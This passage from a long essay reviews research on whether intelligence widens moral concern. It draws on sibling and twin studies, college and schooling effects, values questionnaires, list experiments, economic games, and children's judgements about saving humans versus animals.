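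This finding counts against the view that intelligence makes people care more about the weak in general. If it did, bright children from rich families should also have grown up to favour redistribution, or at least not to oppose it more than their siblings did. Ahlskog's explanation is that more intelligent people are better at working out which policies suit their class. That fits Hume's view. The pattern may not hold everywhere, though, because these twins grew up in mid-twentieth-century Sweden, when class dominated politics.

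In Finland, *Does social intolerance vary according to cognitive styles, genetic cognitive capacity* (Saarinen, Keltikangas‐Järvinen and colleagues, 2022) found that neither a polygenic score for cognition nor performance on cognitive tests predicted social intolerance. The study followed between 960 and 1,679 people, depending on the analysis. Participants rated general statements, such as whether they usually find it easy to like people with very different values, and weren't asked about immigrants or any other particular group.

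The contrast with the British results on racism could mean that intelligence makes people more tolerant of particular groups but not more tolerant in general, which would fit the American feeling-thermometer surveys. But the Finnish tests measured memory, attention and reaction time, and left out vocabulary, the kind of test most closely linked to low prejudice. People may also be poor judges of their own tolerance. And the study compared people from different families, so it doesn't control for shared family background as a sibling comparison would.

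### A sibling study of speciesism

Researchers could use the same methods to find out whether intelligence affects concern for animals. They would give siblings a full IQ test in childhood, before most of them had chosen a diet or a political party, and the Speciesism Scale at about thirty. They would also collect DNA from the siblings and both parents to calculate polygenic scores. Comparing siblings would remove the influence of their shared home, and the polygenic scores would help rule out the effects of teachers, illnesses and friends that only one sibling had.

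The researchers should also measure openness and political views. If the effect on speciesism remained among people with the same politics, party loyalty would be a less likely explanation. If the effect disappeared after adjusting for politics, that wouldn't prove party loyalty was responsible, because concern for animals could itself make people more left-wing. Asking the siblings to divide real money between charities for humans and animals would show whether they act on their stated views.

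The sample would have to be large. For a simple correlation, the number of people needed for a four-in-five chance of a significant result is about 7.85 / r², so a correlation of 0.07, like the one between childhood IQ and vegetarianism, takes about 1,600 people. Within families, the number depends on how alike siblings are. If their IQs correlate at 0.5 and their speciesism scores at 0.3, the formula becomes:

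number of pairs ≈ (7.85 / r²) × (1 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.5)

That gives about 2,200 pairs, or 4,500 people, which is more than ten times as many pairs as in the Minnesota study.

The genetic method needs a far larger sample. If raising the polygenic score by one standard deviation raises IQ by 0.28 standard deviations, as it did in Minnesota, and 15 IQ points change speciesism by 0.07 standard deviations, then the same rise in the score changes speciesism by only 0.28 × 0.07, or about 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small takes about 20,000 people. Adjusting for the parents' scores doubles that number, because only about half of the variation in children's scores comes from which of their parents' genes they happened to inherit.

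| Effect of 15 IQ points on speciesism | People, simple correlation | Sibling pairs | People, genetic method with parents' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1,600 | 2,200 | 41,000 |
| 0.15 | 350 | 490 | 8,900 |

The lower row may be more realistic, because it matches the estimated British link between childhood IQ and readiness to give up meat. A scale from 1 to 7 might measure more of that readiness than a question about diet does. Better polygenic scores would also help. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* reports one that correlates with intelligence at 0.45. If it worked equally well within families, the sample needed would fall from 41,000 people to about 16,000.

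Researchers could use existing data to test whether the twin with the higher cognitive score is more supportive of animal rights. One of the 34 proposals that the Swedish twins rated was to strengthen animal rights, and Petrova lists animal rights among the issues in Ahlskog's measure of social ideology. But if the margin of error were the same as in the 2023 study, 15 IQ points would have to shift support by about a third of a standard deviation for the test to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect. That is more than twice the larger effect in the table.

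The sibling comparison is more practical for detecting an effect as small as 0.07. With 2,200 pairs, an estimate of zero would have a margin of error of about 0.05 either way, small enough to rule out an effect on speciesism as strong as the link between intelligence and vegetarianism in Britain.

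## Minnesota teenagers whose views changed only with college

A sibling study can show that intelligence changes attitudes, but not when the change happens or what causes it. The psychologist Joshua Isen and colleagues studied both questions by asking the same young people about their values at 17, 24 and 29. *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (Petrova, 2026) describes their findings.

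The 2,769 young people came from families in the Minnesota Twin Family Study. All had taken intelligence tests, and at each age they answered a questionnaire on traditional values, covering obscenity, religious authority and strict discipline for children. At 17, before most of them had started college, intelligence was unrelated to their answers. Those who later went to a four-year university were slightly more traditional than the rest. Isen and colleagues suggest that conventional teenagers do what parents and teachers expect of them, which helps them get into university.

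The differences appeared in their twenties. People who never went to college became slightly more traditional, and their intelligence made no measurable difference to how much they changed. People who went to college became less traditional, and those with high intelligence scores accounted for most of that shift. The pattern was strongest among those who went on to graduate or professional school.

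Isen and colleagues also surveyed 3,291 of the parents, once, in middle age. Parents with higher scores were much less traditional if they had been to college, but the link was weak among those who had stopped after high school. So the pattern isn't limited to one generation's colleges, although nearly everyone in the study was white and from the Upper Midwest.

### Mediation and moderation

When researchers adjust for education, they usually think of it as a mediator, meaning that intelligence gets people into college and college changes whoever attends. Isen and colleagues propose that education is a moderator, meaning that it makes the effect of intelligence stronger or weaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 high scorers go to college, compared with 200 of 1,000 low scorers. The table shows how many points less traditional each group becomes between ages 17 and 29.

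| Group | People | If college is a mediator | If college is a moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers, college | 600 | 10 | 7 |
| High scorers, no college | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Low scorers, college | 200 | 10 | 1 |
| Low scorers, no college | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Average for all high scorers | 1,000 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Average for all low scorers | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2 |

In both columns, the average high scorer moves four points further than the average low scorer, so a researcher who ignored education couldn't tell the two cases apart. Comparing only graduates would distinguish them, because high and low scorers who attend college change equally if college is only a mediator, but differ by six points if it is a moderator. Sending everyone to college would eliminate the gap between high and low scorers in the mediator case and widen it to six points in the moderator case, while closing every college would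 eliminate it in both.

Researchers can test for moderation by adding a product term to their model:

change = a + b × IQ + c × college + d × (IQ × college)

Here college is 1 for people who attended and 0 for everyone else, so the effect of IQ is b for people who didn't attend and b + d for those who did. Isen and colleagues found an effect of intelligence among those who attended and no measurable effect among those who didn't, so b was close to zero and d was not. The estimate of b is probably less certain than that of d. Bright teenagers mostly go to college, so the group that didn't go would contain few very high scorers, and the study could miss a small effect.

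Moderation also reconciles this result with the Minnesota adoption study, in which siblings with higher IQs were more left-wing even after adjustment for education. Adjusting for education removes mediation but not moderation. If 70 per cent of the participants had been to college, an effect of 0.33 standard deviations among them and none among the rest would average 0.23, the figure the adoption study reported.

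### Rebellious teenagers

Bright teenagers may have had leanings of their own at 17, even though intelligence and views weren't linked at that age. *The clashing nature of rebelliousness* (2022), an analysis of 3,330 Minnesotan 17-year-olds, found that those who rejected traditional values had lower grades, had sex earlier, drank or took drugs more heavily and struck their teachers as more defiant, all of which were associated with lower intelligence. Teenagers may therefore reject their church's teaching for different reasons, such as having read the arguments against it or hating being told what to do.

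A negative link through problem behaviour can cancel out a positive link between IQ and nontraditional views. As an invented example, suppose problem behaviour correlates at -0.3 with IQ and at 0.3 with nontraditional views, and IQ and nontraditional views don't correlate at all. Among equally rebellious teenagers, IQ and nontraditional views would then correlate at about 0.1. In the 1970 British cohort, children with higher IQs were already more likely to be vegetarian at 16.

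The link appeared only among people who went to college. If rebelliousness had been hiding it and then faded with age, the link should also have appeared among people in their twenties who skipped college.

### Why abler students change more

Isen and colleagues expected this result because colleges encourage students to question the existing social order, and more able students should absorb this lesson more deeply. These students may reason their way to new views, or they may be good at learning whatever their teachers want them to learn. Both would lead students away from tradition on a liberal campus, so it is hard to tell which is happening.

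It would be easier to tell whether intelligence causes wider moral concern if we could study a military academy that taught its cadets not to care about people across the border. Two of its cadets might be Anna, with an IQ of 130, and Ben, with an IQ of 100.

Singer's argument predicts that if intelligence works through reasoning, Anna will notice sooner than Ben that nobody has explained why a border should matter, and will end up caring more about foreigners than he does.

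If it works through absorbing what teachers value, Anna will learn the academy's doctrine more thoroughly and end up more indifferent than Ben.

Isen and colleagues also suggest that intelligent people may be quicker to see which views carry prestige. If so, Anna would notice early that the cadets who get promoted speak coldly of foreigners, and she would start doing the same. Her private views might not change, and if a new commander admired compassion, she would be among the first to express it.

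The remaining possibility is that intelligence matters mainly through admissions. Able students get into more demanding colleges, some of which have a more progressive culture. In that case Anna and Ben, who entered the same academy, should change by the same amount. But if the academy admitted only high scorers, its graduates would still be cleverer and more indifferent than most people.

Only the first explanation predicts that intelligence would widen concern in such a place, and the people who didn't go to college are a problem for it. An electrician with an IQ of 125 can think about authority as well as a graduate with the same score, yet in Minnesota people like him didn't become less traditional. Singer could answer that people reason by arguing with each other, and that many first meet the arguments at college.

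*Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* sets out a model of how that might work. Arguments from harm and fairness support some moral positions better than others. People have to understand an argument to know that it is about harm or fairness, so abler people should favour the better-supported positions more often. The effect should be larger among liberals, who rely more exclusively on such arguments. The model gives reasoning a real role but is closer to Hume's view than to Singer's. Under this model, Anna's ability would make less difference in an academy full of cadets who cared mainly about loyalty and obedience.

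Isen and colleagues doubt that classmates were the main influence. Other research suggests that intelligent people resist peer pressure, yet the most intelligent students' views changed most, so professors and courses seem more likely causes. This argument isn't strong, because someone who resists peer pressure may still imitate classmates she admires.

Isen and colleagues did not assign anyone to college either. In *Not by g alone*, McGue, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied Minnesotans who had finished college with IQs of 90 or below to see what besides ability contributes to getting a degree. Those other factors could also affect values. People who skip college also tend to marry and have children younger, which may make them more traditional. This could even produce some of the moderation, if the most able graduates stay in education longest and delay having children the most.

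### Less concern for order, but no more for others

Like the questions about obedience in the adoption study, the questionnaire on traditional values doesn't measure concern for others.

Broćić and Miles (2021), in *College and the "Culture War"*, measured concern for others (care and fairness) separately from concern for social order (loyalty, authority and purity). They used a national survey that followed 2,012 Americans from their teens until they were between 23 and 29. They found that education reduced concern for social order and made no measurable difference to concern for others.

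The effect on social order depended on what people studied. Graduates in the humanities, arts and social sciences scored 0.34 standard deviations lower than people who had never enrolled (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.49). Science and engineering graduates scored 0.21 lower, and business and agriculture graduates scored about the same as people who had never enrolled. If college changed values by making people better thinkers in general, business students should have changed too. The differences fit better with students adopting their department's outlook, though students who choose sociology may already differ from those who choose accountancy.

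Many graduates also became more certain that there are definite rights and wrongs. Broćić and Miles think this fits poorly with the view that education works by making thinking more sophisticated, since sophisticated thinkers ought to be more flexible. It fits better with Singer's account, in which the "escalator of reason" leads to a definite conclusion.

The finding about concern for others has weaknesses. Broćić and Miles measured it only once, in the last round, so they couldn't track how it changed as they could with moral certainty. Instead, they adjusted for family background, school grades and teenage attitudes to marginalised groups. Nearly everyone endorses care and fairness in a questionnaire, which leaves little room for college to raise the score. And because the researchers didn't compare people by intelligence, the average could hide a rise among the ablest students. Still,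 college most clearly changed respect for authority and tradition, which is also what changed among the bright students in Minnesota.

### Pupils kept in school by law

Governments have sometimes raised the school-leaving age, making pupils stay who would otherwise have left. A child born just after the cut-off date has to stay longer than one born just before it, but the two should otherwise be much alike. In *Education and Anti-Immigration Attitudes*, Cavaille and Marshall (2018) compared people born on either side of the cut-off for six reforms in Denmark, France, Great Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden. The reforms added only about 0.3 years of schooling on average, since many pupils would have stayed anyway. To estimate the effect of a full year, they divided the difference in attitudes by the difference in schooling.

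They found that an extra year of secondary school made people substantially less likely to oppose immigration or to feel close to a far-right party. So education seems to change some attitudes, not just attract people who already hold them.

People can oppose immigration without lacking moral concern for immigrants, though. Those with better qualifications may oppose it less because they have less reason to fear competition for jobs. Cavaille and Marshall, in their *Online Appendix*, therefore checked whether the reforms had changed people's basic values. Respondents rated, on a six-point scale, how much they resembled a person who thinks that everyone in the world should be treated equally. Among 28,209 people, the answers of those just before and just after the cut-off differed by 0.001 points.

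The result leaves room for an effect, because the margin of error was about 0.05 either way and the reforms had added less than a third of a year of schooling. A full year could have shifted the answer by up to about 0.17 points (0.05 divided by 0.3), which would add up over several years. Cavaille and Marshall aren't surprised by the result, since they think an extra year or so at school is unlikely to change anyone's fundamental values. They suggest that a degree in the humanities or social studies might.

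Other researchers have found similar effects on attitudes to immigration. *Does Education Affect Attitudes Towards Immigration?* (2018) used a West German reform and estimated that an extra year of schooling made people about six percentage points less likely to be very concerned about immigration. *Wish You Were Here?* (2015) pooled reforms from across Europe and found that education made people more positive about immigrants. Cavaille and Marshall object that about half of that sample came from countries where they found little sign that the reform had lengthened schooling. In Italy and Spain, attitudes to immigrants improved after the cut-off even though schooling apparently didn't increase, so the improvement must have had another cause or been due to chance.

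British results are mixed, and schooling doesn't push people in the same political direction on everything. The 1972 reform raised the share of pupils who stayed in school until 16 from about 85 to 95 per cent, but the pupils it affected grew up with much the same views on immigration as slightly older people. *Education and Voting Conservative* (Marshall, 2015) found that each extra year of late high school caused by a British reform raised the chance of voting Conservative by 12 percentage points.

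Evidence from the reforms also can't separate the effects of education and intelligence, because schooling raises test scores. Cavaille and Marshall cite a Swedish study in which an earlier reform improved men's results on the army's enlistment tests. An extra year at school might therefore change attitudes by making people more intelligent, teaching them what educated people think or helping them get a better job. And the reforms affected teenagers who would otherwise have left school, few of whom probably went on to college, where the Minnesotans' views changed.

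A more direct test would need intelligence scores from before the leaving age. Researchers could then check whether a reform changed the attitudes of high scorers more than those of low scorers, as the Minnesota results suggest it should. This test would be most informative in a country whose schools discourage sympathy for outsiders. *Could Education Foster Anti-Immigrant Attitudes?* (2025) uses evidence from China to argue that education may not always have the effect that researchers find in liberal democracies. If extra schooling somewhere turned pupils against immigrants, and affected the highest scorers most, it would be hard to attribute the change to reason in Singer's sense.

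## What high scorers say about their values, and how they behave

Answers to questions about obedience or immigration can reflect politics as much as concern for others, so some psychologists ask about values more generally. Two recent studies compared people's answers to these broader questions with their intelligence scores, and the results seem to conflict. British adults with higher scores put less weight on caring for people who suffer, while Australian adults with higher scores put more weight on helping others.

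*Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (Zakharin and Bates, 2025) used a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory. According to this theory, moral judgements rest on six kinds of intuition. Care and equality are about how individuals are treated. Loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality (the idea that rewards should match contributions) help hold groups together.

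Zakharin and Bates ran two studies, which Dolan (2025) describes in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*. In the first, 802 people answered the questionnaire, and 463 of them took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning about two weeks later. In the second, 857 new participants completed the questionnaire and the tests in one session, and the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. The table shows how strongly general intelligence was linked to each group of foundations.

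| Foundations | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Care and equality | -0.19 | -0.18 |
| Loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality | -0.24 | -0.25 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a coefficient of -0.19 predicts that someone with an IQ of 115 will score at about the 42nd percentile for care and equality. Zakharin and Bates think analytical thinking may weaken the gut reactions behind moral convictions of every kind, but they say the direction of causation is uncertain.

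The much larger Australian study, *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values* (Anglim and Marty, 2024), analysed intelligence tests and a values questionnaire that 15,552 adults completed as part of a job application. People with higher scores placed more value on self-direction, benevolence and universalism, and less on security, tradition and conformity. All these links were weak, according to *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024).

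Universalism is the closest of these values to a wide moral circle, because it covers concern for all humanity. Benevolence often means concern for family and friends, which someone with a very small moral circle can also have. Hedrih adds that verbal ability accounted for the whole link between intelligence and both values. Abstract reasoning, which is closer to the reasoning Singer's argument requires, was related only to security and tradition. Earlier studies had likewise found that prejudice was linked more strongly to vocabulary than to solving unfamiliar problems.

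### Agreeing with every statement

Both results could come partly from the way the questionnaires work. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) prints the full questionnaire that Zakharin and Bates used. It has 36 statements, six for each foundation, and people rate how well each describes them or their opinions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). One of the care statements is "We should all care for people who are in emotional pain." Agreeing with a statement always raises a person's score.

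A questionnaire like this can't separate moral conviction from a general tendency to agree with statements. If people with lower test scores agree more readily, they will seem to care more about everything, which is the pattern Zakharin and Bates found.

On fairness, high scorers scored lower on both equality and proportionality, which makes acquiescence more plausible. One equality statement is that people who work together should share the rewards equally, even if some worked harder. One proportionality statement is that a worker's effort should affect the size of their raise. People who reject one of these ideas would normally lean towards the other, and in Britain high scorers tend to oppose redistribution, so we might expect them to score low on equality and high on proportionality. But Atari and colleagues point out that equality and proportionality aren't opposite ends of one scale,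 so someone could sincerely care little about either.

The claim that less intelligent people are more acquiescent is less certain than it sounds. In *Are acquiescent and extreme response styles related to low intelligence and education?*, Meisenberg and Williams (2008) found that less educated people in the World Values Survey agreed more readily and chose more extreme answers. Since most people probably agree that we should care for those in pain, a habit of choosing the most extreme answer would raise care scores too.

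Havan, Halama and colleagues (2024), in *Who agrees more?*, studied 210 Slovak adults and found no clear link between acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, and either verbal ability or education. They measured acquiescence with a self-esteem questionnaire in which half the statements were positive and half negative, so anyone who agreed with all of them was contradicting themselves. Acquiescence correlated at -0.09 with the ability to solve verbal analogies and at 0.08 with education.

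These figures help to show how much acquiescence could explain. If it is the only reason that intelligence and care scores are linked, then:

link between intelligence and care = r(intelligence, acquiescence) × r(acquiescence, care score)

If intelligence and acquiescence correlate at -0.3, acquiescence would have to correlate with care scores at about 0.63, accounting for 40 per cent of their variance, to produce a link of -0.19 between intelligence and care scores. If intelligence and acquiescence correlate at only -0.09, as in the Slovak sample, acquiescence couldn't produce a link stronger than -0.09 even if the care scores measured nothing else. But that sample had only 210 people, so the true Slovak correlation could be anywhere from about -0.22 to 0.05. Acquiescence probably explains part of the British result, but perhaps not all of it.

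Researchers could help settle this by adding reversed statements, such as "Other people's suffering is none of my business". High scorers should agree with that more often than low scorers if they care less about others, and less often if they are only less inclined to agree with statements in general.

### Comparing each value with the rest

The Australian questionnaire has the same weakness. Each of its 57 items describes someone with a particular goal, such as having new experiences, and agreement always raises a score. Researchers often deal with this by centring the answers, or subtracting each person's average rating from all of their ratings. The scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), recommends centred scores for some analyses but not for others.

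Centring removes acquiescence but can create a misleading result of its own. In this invented example, three people rate values from 1 to 6.

| | Benevolence and universalism | Tradition and security | Average rating | Benevolence after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Person B | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| Person C | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | +1.5 |

A and B have the same priorities, but A agrees more readily, so the raw ratings make B look less benevolent. Centring corrects this. A and C rated benevolence equally, but C looks more benevolent after centring, only because C cares less about tradition and security.

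If A has a low intelligence score and B and C have high ones, comparing A with B on raw ratings gives a result like the British one, and comparing A with C on centred ratings gives a result like the Australian one. In both cases, the high scorer may care about other people as much as A does.

Borg and Bardi (2016) argue in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* that a person's average rating is informative, because someone who gives every value a low rating may be less guided by values than other people. In that case B does care less than A, centring hides the difference, and Zakharin and Bates may be right that intelligence goes with weaker moral conviction in general. If the Australian results came from raw ratings, acquiescence would have weakened the positive link with benevolence, so the true link would be somewhat stronger than the reported one.

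In a smaller Australian study, *Predicting Employee Attitudes to Workplace Diversity from Personality, Values, and Cognitive Ability*, Anglim, Sojo and colleagues (2019) gave 731 working adults the same kind of questionnaire. They added up each person's ratings for pleasure, achievement and power, then subtracted their ratings for universalism and benevolence. The result correlated with intelligence at -0.01, so people with high intelligence scores put others ahead of themselves no more than people with low scores did.

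Acquiescence doesn't quite cancel out in that calculation, because the researchers added three values and subtracted two, so someone who agrees with everything would look slightly more selfish. If low scorers were more acquiescent, high scorers should have looked less selfish by comparison, but they didn't. The same study found a clear negative link between intelligence and conservatism (-0.28), meaning the weight people put on tradition, conformity and security relative to independence and excitement. As in the studies of college students, high scorers differed from low scorers more in their attitudes to order than in their concern for others.

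### Answers that might impress an employer

The 15,552 Australians were applying for jobs, so they had a reason to give answers that looked good. Social desirability bias could create a link between intelligence and stated values if more intelligent applicants are better at guessing what an employer wants.

*The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores* (Schilling, Becker and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea by pooling 66 studies with 46,265 participants. Intelligence was unrelated to how conscientious people said they were when they had no job or place at stake (a correlation of 0.001), but the correlation was 0.13 when they were applying for something or pretending to. For agreeableness, which is closer to benevolence, the correlation rose from 0.055 to 0.105.

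The correlation rose less among real job applicants than among volunteers pretending to be applicants. Among real applicants, the correlation between intelligence and agreeableness was 0.078, hardly different from the figure when nothing was at stake. If benevolence behaves like agreeableness, clever applicants' guesses about what employers want would explain a correlation of only about 0.02.

Applicants do adjust their answers about values. In *Values assessment for personnel selection*, 7,884 job applicants said they valued universalism and conformity considerably more, and power and self-direction considerably less, than 1,806 similar people who weren't applying for anything. But Anglim and Marty found that more intelligent applicants claimed to value conformity less than other applicants did, and self-direction more, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if they were just better at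 adjusting their answers. So faking might have contributed to the link between intelligence and universalism, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

People can also want to look good when no employer is assessing them. At least six months after the job application, Anglim and colleagues invited their 731 participants to say, in a confidential survey about workplace prejudice, whether certain kinds of worker were less productive or caused more difficulties than others.

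| Prejudice against | General intelligence | Verbal ability | Abstract reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority workers | -0.18 | -0.22 | -0.12 |
| Women | -0.17 | -0.23 | -0.11 |
| Workers with a disability | -0.07 | -0.14 | -0.01 |
| Older workers | -0.06 | -0.17 | 0.03 |

General intelligence was clearly linked only to lower racism and sexism, which are probably the prejudices that educated people condemn most. If intelligent people were more concerned about disadvantaged workers in general, we'd expect the links to be about equally strong for all four groups. The uneven pattern fits the suggestion, made about the Minnesota students, that intelligent people are quick to notice which views carry prestige. But the questions were partly factual, so someone who says disabled workers are less productive may be thinking of jobs that some disabilities make harder, and may still care about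 disabled people's interests.

### List experiments

Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how common an embarrassing opinion is without asking anyone to admit to it. They randomly split people into two groups. One group sees a list of, say, four harmless statements, and each person reports how many they agree with but not which ones. The other group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I would be unhappy if immigrants moved in next door".

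Suppose people who see the short list agree with 2.4 statements on average, and people who see the long list agree with 2.7. The lists were assigned at random, so the two groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often. The extra 0.3 must come from the sensitive statement, so about 30 per cent of people agree with it. If only 20 per cent say so when asked directly, about a third of those who hold the view are hiding it.

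Researchers make the same comparison separately for graduates and everyone else to find out whether educated people are more likely to hide their views. In this invented example, graduates look much more tolerant than everyone else when asked directly, but most of the gap disappears in the list experiment.

| | Hold the view, direct question | Hold the view, list experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 20% | 35% |
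| Non-graduates | 35% | 40% |

Alexander Janus (2010) ran a test of this kind in the United States for *The Influence of Social Desirability Pressures on Expressed Immigration Attitudes*. He found that direct questions understated white Americans' opposition to immigration, especially among college graduates and people who called themselves liberal. So at least some of the difference between more and less educated Americans in immigration surveys comes from what people are willing to say.

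This makes the evidence from school-leaving reforms harder to interpret. An extra year of schooling made Europeans less likely to say they opposed immigration, but it may have either changed their views or taught them which ones to hide. But Janus compared people by education rather than IQ, and people who learn at university to hide an opinion may not have high IQs.

List experiments are also imprecise, because people's answers to the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. If the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 1, and 500 people see each list, the estimate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With 500 graduates and 500 non-graduates seeing each list, the margin for the difference between the two groups is about 18 points. An experiment of that size could easily miss the 10-point difference in concealment in the invented example.

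No published list experiment appears to have tested whether people with high intelligence scores hide indifference to animals. Such an experiment could use "It doesn't bother me if farm animals suffer" as the sensitive statement. People may have less reason to hide this view than racism, since most of their friends eat meat. If so, questionnaires about animals would be more trustworthy than those about race, and high scorers' skill at spotting the socially approved answer would matter less.

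### Agreeing in principle

People can also sincerely hold a principle and still be unwilling to make sacrifices for it. Among the white Americans in Wodtke's research, high scorers on the General Social Survey's vocabulary quiz were more likely than low scorers to support racial equality in principle, but no more likely to support a range of policies meant to reduce racial inequality.

Wodtke argues that intelligence may help members of a dominant group defend their position in more refined terms. A crude defence of segregation no longer persuades people, so the most articulate give it up first, while still opposing policies that might leave them worse off. Both Hume's view and Singer's allow for this behaviour.

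A more charitable explanation is that high scorers may want black and white children to have equal chances but doubt that a particular programme will help, just as people who care equally about the poor can disagree about redistribution. To distinguish this from self-interest, researchers could compare high scorers' support for policies that seem equally likely to work but require different levels of sacrifice from white people. If high scorers supported only the policies that required little sacrifice, self-interest would be the better explanation.

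### Donations, votes and cars

Actions that cost money are harder to fake than questionnaire answers. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) describes research by the economists Oscar Erixson and Mikael Elinder, who linked Swedish enlistees' intelligence scores to official records of what they later did. People who scored one standard deviation higher were 40 per cent more likely to give to charity, 31 per cent more likely to vote and 14 per cent more likely to own an environmentally friendly car.

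These percentages are relative. If 10 in 100 people with an IQ of 100 gave to charity, about 14 in 100 people with an IQ of 115 would. The voting figure can't be a relative increase in turnout at Swedish general elections, because turnout is already above 80 per cent and the result would be over 100. It presumably refers to odds, or to an election with a lower turnout.

Erixson and Elinder also checked whether high scorers gave more because they earned more. PsyPost reports that income did not explain the link between scores and giving, and that high scorers in a smaller survey described themselves as more altruistic. This is better evidence than a questionnaire alone because it shows that high scorers gave more as well as describing themselves as more generous.

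Behaviour in official records is still only loosely connected to the moral circle. A donor may be supporting famine relief in another country or a sports club that his own children use. People may vote for a party because it promises to cut their taxes, or buy an electric car to save on fuel. Official records also leave out most kindness, such as driving an elderly neighbour to hospital every week. In Caviola and colleagues' research, people's speciesism scores helped to predict how they split donations between humans and animals. A study like this would also need intelligence scores to show whether intelligence is related to such choices.

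### Giving to someone who can't give back

Economists test generosity towards the powerless with the dictator game. The experimenter gives one player some money, perhaps $10, and the player decides how much to pass to an anonymous stranger. The stranger has to accept the decision and never finds out who made it. Since the stranger can't reward generosity or punish greed, a player who wants only money for himself should keep it all.

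The results for intelligence are inconsistent, even within a single experiment. *Too Smart to Be Selfish?* (Chen, Chiu and colleagues, 2013) compared students' generosity in the dictator game with their university grades and their scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Students with higher maths scores on the SAT gave more, but those with higher grades gave less. Grades depend on effort and ambition as well as ability, so the SAT result may be better evidence about intelligence. But a maths test is a narrow measure of intelligence, and a class of students covers only a small part of its range.

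The recipient in a dictator game is also usually another student. He is powerless for a few minutes, but the player knows that he is an equal, and may be following a habit of fairness that is useful elsewhere. A version in which the money goes to an animal sanctuary would come closer to testing whether intelligent people care more about weaker beings.

Cooperation in repeated games is weaker evidence of concern for others, because it can be profitable. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do.

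| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get $3 | You get $0 |
| You defect | You get $5 | You get $1 |

In a single round, defecting pays better whatever the other player does. Suppose instead that after every round there is a 75 per cent chance of another, so the game lasts four rounds on average. Suppose also that the other player will cooperate until you defect and then never again. If you always cooperate, you can expect to make 4 × $3 = $12. If you defect from the start, you get $5 in the first round and $1 in each later round, of which there are three on average, so you can expect to make $8. A player who cares only about money should therefore cooperate. With these payoffs, that is true whenever the chance of another round is above 50 per cent.

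In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) found that groups of more intelligent people cooperated much more over time in repeated games. The effect was strongest in games where players had to give up an immediate gain to avoid a later loss, as we'd expect if intelligence helped them see what was in their own interest. Groups of more agreeable people also cooperated more, but only for a while.

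This matches Pinker's argument that reasoning creatures who can hurt each other will agree not to. But the $12 depends on the other player's ability to stop cooperating. If the other player had to cooperate whatever happened, defecting would pay $20 over four rounds, and a selfish player who was good at calculating would defect every time.

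## Children, and countries outside the usual samples

Nearly all the attitudes discussed so far are those of Western teenagers and adults. Younger children are a useful contrast because they reason less well than adults. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and Caviola (2021) found that children care more about animals than adults do, which is the opposite of what we might expect if better reasoning widens the moral circle.

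Researchers told 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 American adults that two boats were sinking, nobody on board could swim, and there was time to save only one boat. Participants could choose a boat or say they couldn't decide. The table shows their answers when each boat had one passenger.

| Choice | Save the human | Save the animal | Can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or dog, children | 35% | 28% | 37% |
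| Human or dog, adults | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Human or pig, children | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| Human or pig, adults | 93% | 3% | 4% |

Choosing between one human and 100 dogs, 71 per cent of the children saved the dogs and 61 per cent of the adults saved the human. Wilks and Caviola write in their abstract that "almost all adults" chose the human, which overstates the result for dogs.

The children differed from adults even when each boat had one passenger, so they weren't just picking the fuller boat. The pattern remained after the researchers excluded children who had, for example, saved ten plates instead of a person. In a second study, 61 children and 64 adults predicted what a man who always does the right thing would do. The gap was about as large, so the children weren't just saying which animals they liked. The children also didn't think more highly of animals' minds than the adults did,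 since both groups gave similar ratings for how clever dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel.

### Clever monkeys

Adults might save the human because they value humans as such, or because they value intelligence and humans have more of it. To separate these motives, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (*Becoming Speciesist*, 2025) told participants a story in which magical snow had made some people and monkeys really smart, and left others unable to speak, solve hard puzzles or plan ahead. All of them could feel pain and emotion equally. The participants were 58 children and 64 adults in the United States, and 94 children and 91 adults in Spain. The children were aged six to ten.

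The table shows the human's lead, which is the percentage who saved the human minus the percentage who saved the monkey. A negative number means that more people saved the monkey.

| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart human or less smart monkey | 77 | -12 | 71 | 27 |
| Smart human or equally smart monkey | 62 | 14 | 60 | 18 |
| Less smart human or equally limited monkey | 58 | -3 | 56 | 22 |
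| Less smart human or smart monkey | 16 | -5 | 16 | -19 |
| Smart human or even smarter monkey | 20 | -41 | 9 | -45 |

When the human and the monkey were equally intelligent, adults in both countries favoured the human by about 60 points, and children by 22 at most. So adults seem to give more weight to species than children do. Adults also give weight to intelligence, since the human's lead among American adults fell from 77 points to 16 when the monkey was smart and the human wasn't. Between two humans, American adults favoured the smarter one by 50 points, while American children had no preference on average. Spanish adults and children differed much less, favouring the smarter human by 37 and 31 points respectively.

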